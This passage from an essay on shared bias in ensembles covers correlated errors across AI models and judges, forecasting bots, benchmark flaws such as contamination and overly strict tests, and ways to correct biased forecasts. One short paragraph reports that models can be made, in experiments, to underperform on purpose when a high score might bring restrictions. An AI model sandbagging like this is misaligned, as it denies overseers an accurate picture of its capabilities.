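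Chen also explains why β in a large pool tends to be higher than the correlations suggest. Suppose 5% of questions defeat every model, and on the rest each model is wrong 30% of the time, independently of the others. With m models, β is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.3^m, which is 7.6% with three models and 5.0% with ten. It never falls below 5%, however many models we add. A common statistical model that uses only the average pairwise correlation predicts that β will keep falling towards zero.

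For the 67 models on the maths problems, that statistical model predicted a β of 2.1%. Using the separate correlation for every pair instead of the average raised the prediction only to 2.3%, less than half of the actual 5.2%. Even allowing for the small number of problems (17), Chen estimates that the true β was 1.7 to 3.4 times the first prediction. Counting the questions that every model gets wrong is safer than estimating their number from correlations.

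The count also depends on the test's format. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from questions in the same set, 79 could be fully graded, and every model got the same 10 of those wrong (12.7%). Lucky guessing is a likely reason for the difference. If 52 people guessed at random among four options, all of them would be wrong only about once in three million questions. A β of zero on a multiple-choice test therefore doesn't mean that at least one model knew the answer to each question.

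### Checking for contradictions without an answer key

We need the correct answers to measure β or the correlation between errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) develops a check that can prove some shared errors without them. It uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as the claim that 61 is below 72 and the opposite claim that it is above 72. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, even if we don't know which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim.

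Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim. The check detects these six contradictions, which shows that the models share an error on at least 6% of the pairs. In the other four, at least one model rejects the true claim, so its answers are consistent and cannot be distinguished from correct ones without labels.

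Gorbett and colleagues prove that 6% is the most anyone could certify from these answers alone. If both models say that 61 is above 72 and not below it, their answers alone can't rule out that both models are correct. This is the earlier problem of the common error, which looks the same as the truth when every member makes it. The check also depends on well-formed pairs, because if both claims in a pair are true, two models that accept both have made no mistake.

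The researchers tried the check on 15 publicly downloadable models. Depending on the dataset, it caught between 71% and 98% of the shared errors in the models' direct answers. But the models were also biased toward answering yes, which makes contradictions common. With a stricter threshold for "yes", the check caught between 30% and 78% of these errors on the three datasets the researchers compared. The positive scores in OptimismBench could come from the same bias, since two probabilities that add up to more than 100% are a milder form of accepting both claims.

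The check did worse still with *probes*, small classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity instead of from its answer. The researchers had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which taught them to be consistent. Their remaining errors were often consistent too, and on one dataset the check caught only 5% of the errors that the main type of probe shared. So a panel that rarely contradicts itself may still be consistently wrong.

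Errors were less correlated across model families than within them, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted was not consistently lower. With the main type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, while the share fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

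To see why the benefit is so small, suppose two models each accept a share p of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share that both accept is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each model's error rate p is 20% and the correlation ρ between their errors is 0.36, both models are wrong 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while lowering p to 15% with ρ still at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%. A second model that is somewhat more accurate can therefore help more than one from a different family. In the real data, the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs happened to be less accurate than average, which offset some of the gain from lower correlation.

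Kohli's panel also shows that the company name is a poor guide to whether two models will make different mistakes. Pairs of judges from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from two families, and the most similar of all was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93.

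### When choosing the members helps

Dropping weak members can greatly improve a panel's forecasts, though it can't remove a bias that all the members share. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A score of zero means that the two sides did equally well. The team of the ten best bots scored −0.26 points per question, a difference from zero that could easily be due to chance, while the team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The top-ten team had scored −20.03 a year earlier, so including the other 264 bots erased much of that team's improvement.

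If the 274 bots had been about equally good, with partly independent errors, the larger team should have done slightly better than the smaller one. The weaker bots must have added errors that did not cancel. Anyone who copies the approach should choose bots by their record on earlier questions, because choosing them by their results on the comparison questions would favour bots that had merely been lucky.

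The score compares the ten bots with the professionals, so a score near zero doesn't show that the bots are unbiased. If both teams gave events probabilities ten percentage points too high, the score could still be zero. To measure the bots' bias, we would need each team's average signed error, as in Spiro's study.

Smaller experiments also suggest that the quality of the members matters more than their variety. Kohli's panel had nine judges, and removing any one of six of them made the majority vote more accurate. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models, and on a hard test a trio's majority vote was on average ten points less accurate than its best member. Variety did help when the members were about equally good, though, and three different models then beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

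But selection doesn't always help. Funk (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, studied forecasts of COVID-19 in Europe, where research teams submitted their own epidemic models. Adding more models made the combined forecast better and more stable, but selecting the better ones gave no particular advantage. Perhaps past performance poorly predicted which epidemic model would do best next, whereas some of the AI bots may have been reliably worse than others. We can check whether past performance is a useful guide for our own ensemble by choosing members on one set of past questions and testing the choice on another.

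A panel of models can also include people. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the nine models. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, which defined the correct answer as the one most people gave.

People are also less useful as a second opinion if they have already asked a model. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' later forecasts, but both could have been moving towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear influence from the models, though the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

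There is some evidence that people and models shared biases even before ChatGPT. Metaculus forecasters at that time overestimated events most on largely the same topics as the models do, with a correlation of 0.87. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. But the correlation is based on only five topics, and it disappeared in the questions that resolved later.

### Giving the models a base rate

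OptimismBench included 15 scenarios that stated the base rate, for example that a programme accepts 25% of applicants. Every model repeated the stated rate on these, and the average score was exactly zero. So the models can use a base rate they are given, at least when nothing else in the scenario competes with it. This test is very easy, though, because the question contains the answer. In practice, someone has to choose the reference class and find its base rate, and we have seen that this choice can matter a lot.

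Warning a model about bias works less well. Cho and Koshiyama told GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell by 3.6 points, which they count as removing about a third of its 10-point bias. A general warning doesn't include the size of the bias, so the model has to estimate how much to adjust.

A single detail about the case can have a bigger effect than the warning. Adding one favourable sentence to a scenario, such as that a company's founder had ten years of experience, raised estimates by 13 to 15 points. An unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10 points. Ten years of experience may be a good reason to raise an estimate, but without a record of how experienced founders do, we can't tell whether 13 points is too much. Relying on such details is the inside view again, and if a prompt gives a base rate and then a page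 of encouraging details, the details could easily undo the benefit of the base rate.

A model can also reason about base rates and pick the wrong one. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain type of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the side effects. GPT-5.4 answered "no", partly because the base rate for such an exact finding was low. But Wu and colleagues had built their questions from published results and false versions of those results, and "yes" was the right answer to about 43% of them. A model given this information would have started from a much higher rate. The low rate is reasonable for a finding picked at random from all those someone could imagine.

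More background information helped only a little with dates. On advances from after its training, GPT-5.4 gained 0.07 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, when it could search the web for material from before its cutoff. Unrestricted search, which could find the actual publication, added another 0.44. Answering every question with the average date of all the test advances would have scored 0.857, against 0.270 for GPT-5.4 without search. The comparison isn't fair, because nobody could have known that average in advance, but it shows how much of the models' error came from dating the advances too late as a group. A good base rate for dates could reduce that error.

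If we give a panel the base rate, we should not count its agreement as extra evidence. Suppose we tell nine models that similar projects took a median of 24 months, and all nine forecast about 24. Their forecasts repeat one piece of evidence, the record of past projects. To find out what the models can add, we should ask for forecasts both before and after showing them the base rate, and keep both sets. The first set shows how far the panel differs from the record, and the second shows whether any model has a reason to depart from it.

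## Suites of AI benchmarks

A dozen benchmarks used to judge how useful an AI system is form an ensemble, and they can share a bias just as forecasters can. To look for a shared bias, we first have to say what quantity we want the benchmarks to estimate. A benchmark score is the share of a particular set of tasks that a system passed. It can be too high or too low only as an estimate of something else, such as the share of a company's software problems that the system would solve well enough for the company to use the result.

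The choice of target can change which system looks best. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's model beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on a general capability index and set a record on the maths version, but lost by 164 to 167 on the software version. People and models differ more sharply. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people solve nearly all of the abstract puzzles in tests such as ARC-AGI and do little better than guessing on hard science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank people and models correctly on both kinds of test.

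Raw scores also differ for reasons unrelated to error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 89.3% on a computer-use test and 41.3% on a set of freelance projects. Most of the difference probably comes from the difficulty of the tasks, so the average of the two scores, 65.3%, isn't an estimate of anything in particular.

### What raises scores across a suite

The best-documented case of a benchmark going wrong is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change, and hidden tests check whether it works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, for reasons it gave in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

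One reason was contamination, meaning that models had seen test items during training. OpenAI probed one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Reciting a solution proves that a model saw it but doesn't measure how much its score rose. Better evidence of the size of this effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't require, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. If memory explains all 31 solutions, those problems alone added 6.2 percentage points to GPT-5.2's score. The effect of memory on the other 469 problems is unknown.

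A developer can also tune a model to a type of test without training on the test's items. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, compare this to teaching a student to the SAT. The usual check for both problems is to write new items of the same kind and see whether scores fall. Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, ran this check on GDPval, OpenAI's set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations.

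| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's held-out tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

All five scores fell, by 22.6 points on average, but we can't count the whole drop as bias because the new tasks may be harder. Fable 5 had the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the new ones. If difficulty accounts for its entire 13-point drop, the other four models lost a further 9 to 14 points for some other reason, and tuning to the public tasks is an obvious candidate. A cleaner test would also give both sets of tasks to people, or to models older than the public tasks. Neither could have practised on the public tasks, so any drop in their scores would measure the difference in difficulty.

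Benchmark builders also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and those tend to be the tasks AI does best. Hong and colleagues tested models on work done by Epoch AI staff. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement, such as designing a chart in the organisation's style. If a suite leaves out tasks that call for judgement, every benchmark in it will overstate how much of a job AI can do. Even benchmarks designed around economic value have this problem to some extent. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them and concluded that the tasks were too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could take over whole jobs.

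### What lowers scores across a suite

A model's score depends partly on its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and feeds the results back to it. On nearly the same problems from SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.1 scored 68% with Epoch AI's scaffold and 76.3% in OpenAI's report, according to gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that a February 2026 overhaul of its scaffold, environments and token limits raised scores significantly.

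To check for weak tooling, evaluators can try better *elicitation*, which means giving the same model better tools, clearer instructions or more time. If its score rises, difficulty can't be the reason, because the tasks haven't changed. A suite run on one weak scaffold will understate every model's ability, especially for the models that most need tools.

OpenAI's other reason for giving up on SWE-bench Verified was that some of its tests reject correct answers. OpenAI had at least six engineers independently review each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems (about 82). Some tests required a detail that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

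Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. A system that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the record at the time was 80.9%. These problems are a likely reason scores stalled at about 81%, which surprised forecasters. Epoch AI had earlier been confident that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

This flaw probably affects other coding benchmarks too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to check that one change, not to define what any correct solution must do. Every benchmark that takes its tests from pull requests will therefore tend to be too strict in the same way. Few benchmarks have had such a thorough audit. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a round of reviews in which Epoch AI rated one benchmark as verified and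 three as flawed, and had too little information to judge another four.

In SWE-bench Verified, some errors raised scores and others lowered them. These errors partly cancel, but we can't assume that they cancel exactly or that they will keep cancelling as models change.

Safeguards can also lower scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. If the graders mark every refusal as wrong, the model's score drops by up to nine points, even though a refusal doesn't show whether the model knew the answer.

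A model might also underperform on purpose, for example if it has information suggesting a high score would lead to restrictions. Researchers have produced this behaviour in experiments, but I know of no good estimate of how much it lowers ordinary benchmark scores.

A model that held back equally on every test would look like a less capable model, so comparing its scores across benchmarks wouldn't reveal the difference, though better elicitation might.

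The choice of tasks can also lower scores. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That keeps the test informative about new models, but a suite that drops each task once AI masters it will understate how much of the job AI can do.

### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks into one index

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts easy and hard benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI uses scores from 41 benchmarks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score of a model on a benchmark is

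1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope sets how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. In Epoch AI's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, but about 13 on ARC-AGI.

A statistical program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding values that make the recorded scores likely. It gives a central estimate and a range for each value. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Nothing outside the benchmarks determines these two models' values, so they aren't anchors in the sense used earlier.

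Benchmark scores are the only data in the fit, so it can't separate capability from a bias that affects all the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's example, a model with a capability of 145 should score 49% on WeirdML and 48% on ARC-AGI, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. If practice on similar tests raised a model's scores from the first pair to the second without making it better at real work, the fit would put it at 150 and match both scores perfectly. If practice raised only the ARC-AGI score, no single capability would fit both results, and the mismatch would be a warning.

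As with forecasters who share a bias, adding more benchmarks of the same kind would narrow the range around the estimate without removing the boost. A boost that is the same for every model doesn't distort comparisons between models, because the estimated difficulties shift to offset it. But if newer models gain 10 points a year in real capability and another 4 from better preparation for tests, the index will rise by 14 points a year.

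Mismatches help to find biases that are not shared. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code. They also say that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do.

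Relating the index to work requires linking it to another measurement. Ho and colleagues linked it to METR's time horizons and found a close fit (an R² of 0.85). Extending the trend gave a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. But METR's time horizons also come largely from tasks that a program can grade, so they may share some of the index's bias, and they may not apply to other kinds of work. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, on a broad set of freelance projects, models were no less successful on the projects that took people longer.

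Tests on real work give a more independent comparison. In October 2026, the two leading models in Hong and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Every task would still have needed revision. A month later, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newer models at the top of the index also fell short of the employee standard. We can't calculate a signed gap from these results, because an index value alone doesn't predict what share of tasks a model will complete acceptably.

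### Working out one gap

To measure a signed gap, we need a benchmark and an outside yardstick that give results in the same units, preferably on the same tasks. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) comes close to this. Five AI models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written changes for 95 SWE-bench Verified problems. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, whether they would merge the changes that had passed the tests, without telling them which changes came from AI.

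METR's published gaps imply that about 57.6% of the AI changes passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 22.7%. The first estimate of the gap is therefore

57.6 − 22.7 = +34.9 points

However, the maintainers were an imperfect yardstick. METR also showed them 47 changes written by people, all of which the projects had really merged, and they approved only 68%. If they turned down acceptable AI changes at the same rate, we should divide the AI merge rate by 0.68, which gives 33.4%. The adjusted gap is

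57.6 − 33.4 = +24.2 points

The standard error is 2.7 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 19 to 29 points. That interval leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which has a standard error of about 7 points because it comes from only 47 changes. The gap would be about 20 points if the true figure were 61% and about 27 if it were 75%, so the sign of the gap is much more certain than its size.

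METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. To check this, it had them review 31 such changes, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected solution for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, on problems chosen because a model often failed them. METR was checking whether the particular changes that failed were acceptable.

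Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Even when METR counted any change that was at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the adjusted scores were only about half as high as the test scores, so strict reviewing doesn't fully explain the gap.

The +24 points are a bias if the target is how often a maintainer would merge a model's first attempt. But people usually get comments and another try, and METR expects that better prompting and feedback would fix many of the problems. The gap would probably be smaller if the target were a model working with a reviewer. The comparison also favoured the models in one respect, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests.

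METR suspects that similar lessons apply to other benchmarks. If every coding benchmark in a suite accepts any code that passes its tests, they will all tend to overstate how much of the code is ready to merge. Reweighting the benchmarks won't fix that, but adding one with a stricter standard might.

### When the tasks are harder

FrontierCode tests whether a maintainer would merge a proposed change. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a maintainer's list of requirements, including style and the project's own conventions.

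The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, another coding benchmark, and 29.3% on FrontierCode. FrontierCode has stricter grading and different, probably harder problems, so the 51-point difference isn't a measure of SWE-bench Pro's bias. We can't tell from the two scores how much the grading and the problems each contribute. Someone could separate them by having maintainers review the SWE-bench Pro changes, as METR did, or by counting how many FrontierCode changes pass the hidden tests alone.

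The same caution applies to the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI created to measure how much freelance work AI can do. It contains 240 real projects from 23 fields, totaling more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare each result with what a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, but scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Many of the freelance projects involve 3D models, animation or audio, which require skills that GDPval may hardly test. Most of the gap could come from this difference in tasks, even if both benchmarks accurately measure performance on the tasks they contain.

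It helps to change either the tasks or the grading while holding the other fixed. If only the grading changes, a gap in scores is a bias relative to the stricter standard. If only the tasks change, the gap reflects a difference in difficulty, and it is a bias only when someone uses the easier tasks to estimate performance on the harder ones.

Gaps due to difficulty can close quickly, so the low scores of 2025 were a poor guide to the lasting limits of AI's usefulness. When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of its 240 projects to a professional standard. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% in mid-2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% that November. On FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1.

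Some of the early rise on the Remote Labor Index came with better elicitation. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave models up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise drafts. The Center found that the critic improved results but didn't report by how much, so we can't say how much of the rise came from better models. It also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge that it had tuned on older models, but the AI judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people scored it at 6.25%.

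Even if the difference in standards is constant, the gap between the two scores changes as models improve, because both scores start near 0% and end near 100%. In METR's data, the odds of passing the tests were about 2.7 times the adjusted odds of a merge. The table shows how the gap would change if that ratio stayed the same.

| Changes that pass the tests | Changes maintainers would merge | Gap in points |
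|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 57.6% | 33.4% | 24 |
| 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 97% | 92% | 5 |

METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening by about 10 points a year. The table shows that a gap can widen while scores are low and then shrink, even if the maintainers stay equally strict. The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap for Claude Fable 5.2 may be far from 24 points.

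## Correcting a biased ensemble, and when to leave it alone

The five forecasters expect their project to take about 13 months, while similar projects took a median of 24. Adding 11 months would fix the forecast if they are simply too optimistic, but would make it worse if they know of a reason this project will be unusually quick. Before choosing a correction, we need a rough idea of how likely each explanation is.

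### Bias or information?

Three of the 30 past projects finished within 16 months, the forecasters' highest answer. So before we ask anyone, this project has about a 10% chance of being that quick, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose each forecaster says 16 months or less for 90% of quick projects and 40% of slower ones. Such a forecast is then 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, times as likely for a quick project as for a slower one. If the five forecasters were independent, five such forecasts would be 2.25⁵, or about 58, times as likely, which would raise the odds to 58 to 9, or an 87% chance.

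But the five people work from the same plan. If their tendencies to forecast low have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for effective votes gives 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67. Raising 2.25 to the power of 1.67 instead of 5 gives only 3.9, and the chance of a quick project falls to 30%. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls to 23%. Reweighting the quick and ordinary projects in the record by these chances gives a median forecast of 14 months if the forecasters are independent and 22 months if their correlation is 0.5.

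Using the effective number of votes as an exponent is a shortcut. If anyone kept the old forecasts, it's better to count how often all five went low together on projects that turned out to be ordinary. Independent forecasters would do so 1% of the time (0.4⁵), but forecasters with a strong shared bias might do so 30% of the time. If they go low together on every project, their agreement isn't evidence and the chance stays at 10%.

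The same discount applies to panels of AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten are worth about 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of their comparisons between AI systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis ignored shared errors. *JABER* (2026) builds the discount into a procedure for labelling data. The procedure jointly estimates whether the label is correct and whether the judges share a bias, and updates both estimates with each new judgement.

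A specific, checkable reason can justify leaving the forecasts alone. Suppose the team can reuse most of an earlier design, and records show that half of the quick projects did this but only 5% of the ordinary ones. That multiplies the odds that the project is quick by ten, which gives a 53% chance. Multiplying again by the 3.9 from the forecasts would give 81%, but the forecasters presumably knew about the design, so this counts some of the evidence twice. The right answer is probably in between. "We are a good team" would raise the odds much less, since people on ordinary projects say that too.

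### The dispute over the outside view

People who forecast the effects of advanced AI have argued for two decades about when a case is different enough to set the base rate aside. The economist Robin Hanson, who defends base rates as a discipline, warned in a 2008 post that people usually justify the inside view by explaining why the current case is exceptional, as many did during the dotcom boom. On this view, we should expect to hear good reasons for an exception whether or not the case is exceptional.

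In the email discussion *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) had already suggested a way to find a base rate for events that seem to have no precedent. He proposed collecting past predictions of events that their forecasters called unprecedented, then counting how many came true and how long they took. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that if a reference class isn't immediately obvious, you can't make one up and call the result an outside view.

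Yudkowsky (2010) developed this objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. The classic experiments concern tasks such as homework. In one, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, just as they had on earlier essays. The next essay is much like the earlier ones, so the record is a good guide. Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI does not resemble past cases in this way. One commenter had classed it with prophecies of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had classed it with the rise of farming and industry, while Yudkowsky preferred to compare it with the origin of life. Each class led to the forecast already favoured by the person who chose it, a pattern Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis".

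Hanson replied in the comments that the growth record was one of many arguments and was never meant to end the discussion. Hanson said the real question is how well grounded each side's concepts are, so people should compare the concepts' track records. This standard seems fair but is hard to apply to "self-improving AI", which had no track record in 2010.

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo objected to the term "outside view" and listed eight things that people use it to mean, including trend extrapolation, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and argued that the others benefit undeservedly from the good reputation of reference classes. One of these other uses is adjusting a forecast for bias by an amount chosen intuitively. People who do this tend not to ask whether other biases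 push the other way.

A critical reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term, and that asking people what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this sensible but still advised giving up the term. The disagreement hardly matters for someone deciding whether to correct an ensemble, because both sides would want to see which past cases are in the class, who chose them and how the size of the correction was worked out.

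The problem of choosing a class is especially clear with AI, because two reasonable classes lead to opposite conclusions. One is technologies that transformed work and society. These are very rare, which suggests that AI is unlikely to have that effect in any given year. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, assumed two such transformations in history. After allowing for today's faster technological progress, he put the initial yearly chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person, below 1 in 130.

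In Davidson's preferred model, if the initial yearly chance is 1/N, then after n years without success the chance for the next year is 1/(N + n). AI research began in 1956, so n was 64 at the end of 2020. A starting chance of 1 in 130 then gives a 7.7% probability of AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson also considered technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Estimates of their starting chance ranged from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50, which give probabilities of 4.2% and 12%. After combining several versions of the model, Davidson settled on 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%.

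The other class is past years of AI progress, which has been fast. Broad panels of forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on difficult maths and programming tests, so someone who relies on this record would move their forecasts towards faster progress. Even the central estimate from Davidson's model rises from 4% to 15% when each percentage increase in computing power, instead of each year, counts as an attempt, because computing power was growing quickly.

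Even a single set of events can point both ways. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under hunting and gathering, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Two changes of this kind in two million years make another one look very unlikely soon. But Hanson also counts nine doublings in the hunting era, seven in the farming era and ten so far in the industrial era, which makes another change look overdue. If growth sped up by the same factors as before, 60 to 250, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. (The article says every week to month, which doesn't match its own figures.)

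Part of the conflict disappears once we match each class to a question. The trend in test scores is a good guide to next year's scores, and the rarity of economic transformations is relevant to whether growth will speed up. Both apply to questions such as when AI will be able to do most jobs, where it makes sense to start from how rare transformations are and update on evidence about this particular technology. Davidson meant the 8% as this kind of starting point, and deliberately left out what AI systems could already do. If later progress were ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the 8% would become about 47%. The factor of ten is invented, but arguing about its size is more useful than arguing about which class is the real outside view.

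### Corrections applied to the five forecasts

Suppose we decide the five forecasters are probably biased, and someone kept their forecasts for five of the 30 past projects. Their average forecasts were 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months. The projects took 14, 27, 18, 35 and 21 months. The signed errors (forecast minus actual) are −6, −17, −6, −21 and −5 months, which average −11.

A *fixed shift* subtracts the average signed error from the new forecast, so 13.2 months becomes 24.2. It needs only a few finished projects with forecasts from the same stage of planning. But with five projects, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 2 to 20 months. A fixed shift also fails if the bias depends on project size. A forecast of 5 months would become 16, which is probably too long for a small job.

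A *multiplier* scales the forecast instead, like the uplifts in British transport planning. The five projects were forecast to take 60 months in total and took 115, so the multiplier is 1.92. It needs the same records as the shift but has the opposite flaw, adding too much to large projects if the forecasters miss by about the same number of months each time.

*Regression with a constant* lets the data choose between the two. Wang and colleagues trace it to Granger and Ramanathan, who proposed in 1984 to fit

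outcome = w₀ + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + error

to past data, where f₁, f₂ and so on are the members' forecasts. The weights don't have to add up to one, and the constant w₀ removes a shared bias. Granger and Ramanathan argued that this is better than the standard formula of Bates and Granger whether or not the forecasts are biased. Bordley (1986), in *Linear combination of forecasts with an intercept*, later derived the same equation from Bayesian principles.

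For five forecasters the equation has six unknown numbers, so five projects aren't enough to estimate it. Using the average forecast in place of the five separate ones leaves only two unknowns, and gives

outcome = 9.8 + 1.1 × average forecast

The table compares the three corrections.

| Correction | Forecast of 13.2 months | Forecast of 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Add 11 | 24.2 | 16.0 |
| Multiply by 1.92 | 25.3 | 9.6 |
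| 9.8 + 1.1 × forecast | 24.3 | 15.3 |

The choice hardly matters for the current project, because its forecast of 13.2 months is close to past forecasts. It would matter a lot for a forecast of 5 months, but we can't tell from the data which option is better. The 95% confidence interval for the regression's slope runs from −3.2 to 5.4, so we can't even be sure that projects with longer forecasts take longer.

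More data helps, but regression often performs worse than hoped even then. Clemen and Winkler (1986) warn that estimated weights can be quite unstable without a large data set, especially when the forecasters' errors are highly correlated, as economists' errors often are. Clemen (1986), in *Linear constraints and the efficiency of combined forecasts*, replied to Granger and Ramanathan that restricting the equation can make predictions more accurate because it leaves less to estimate. In forecasts of US national output, the restriction improved accuracy slightly. The fixed shift is one such restriction because it gives the members equal weights that add up to one and estimates only the constant. It is usually the better choice for a group with a few dozen past cases or fewer.

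*Adding the reference class as a member* doesn't require any past forecasts, but someone has to choose its weight. If the class median of 24 months simply joins the five forecasts as a sixth, the average rises only to 15. With half of the total weight, it rises to 18.6. If past forecasts exist, we can calculate the weight that would have worked best:

w = (P − X) / (P + C − 2X)

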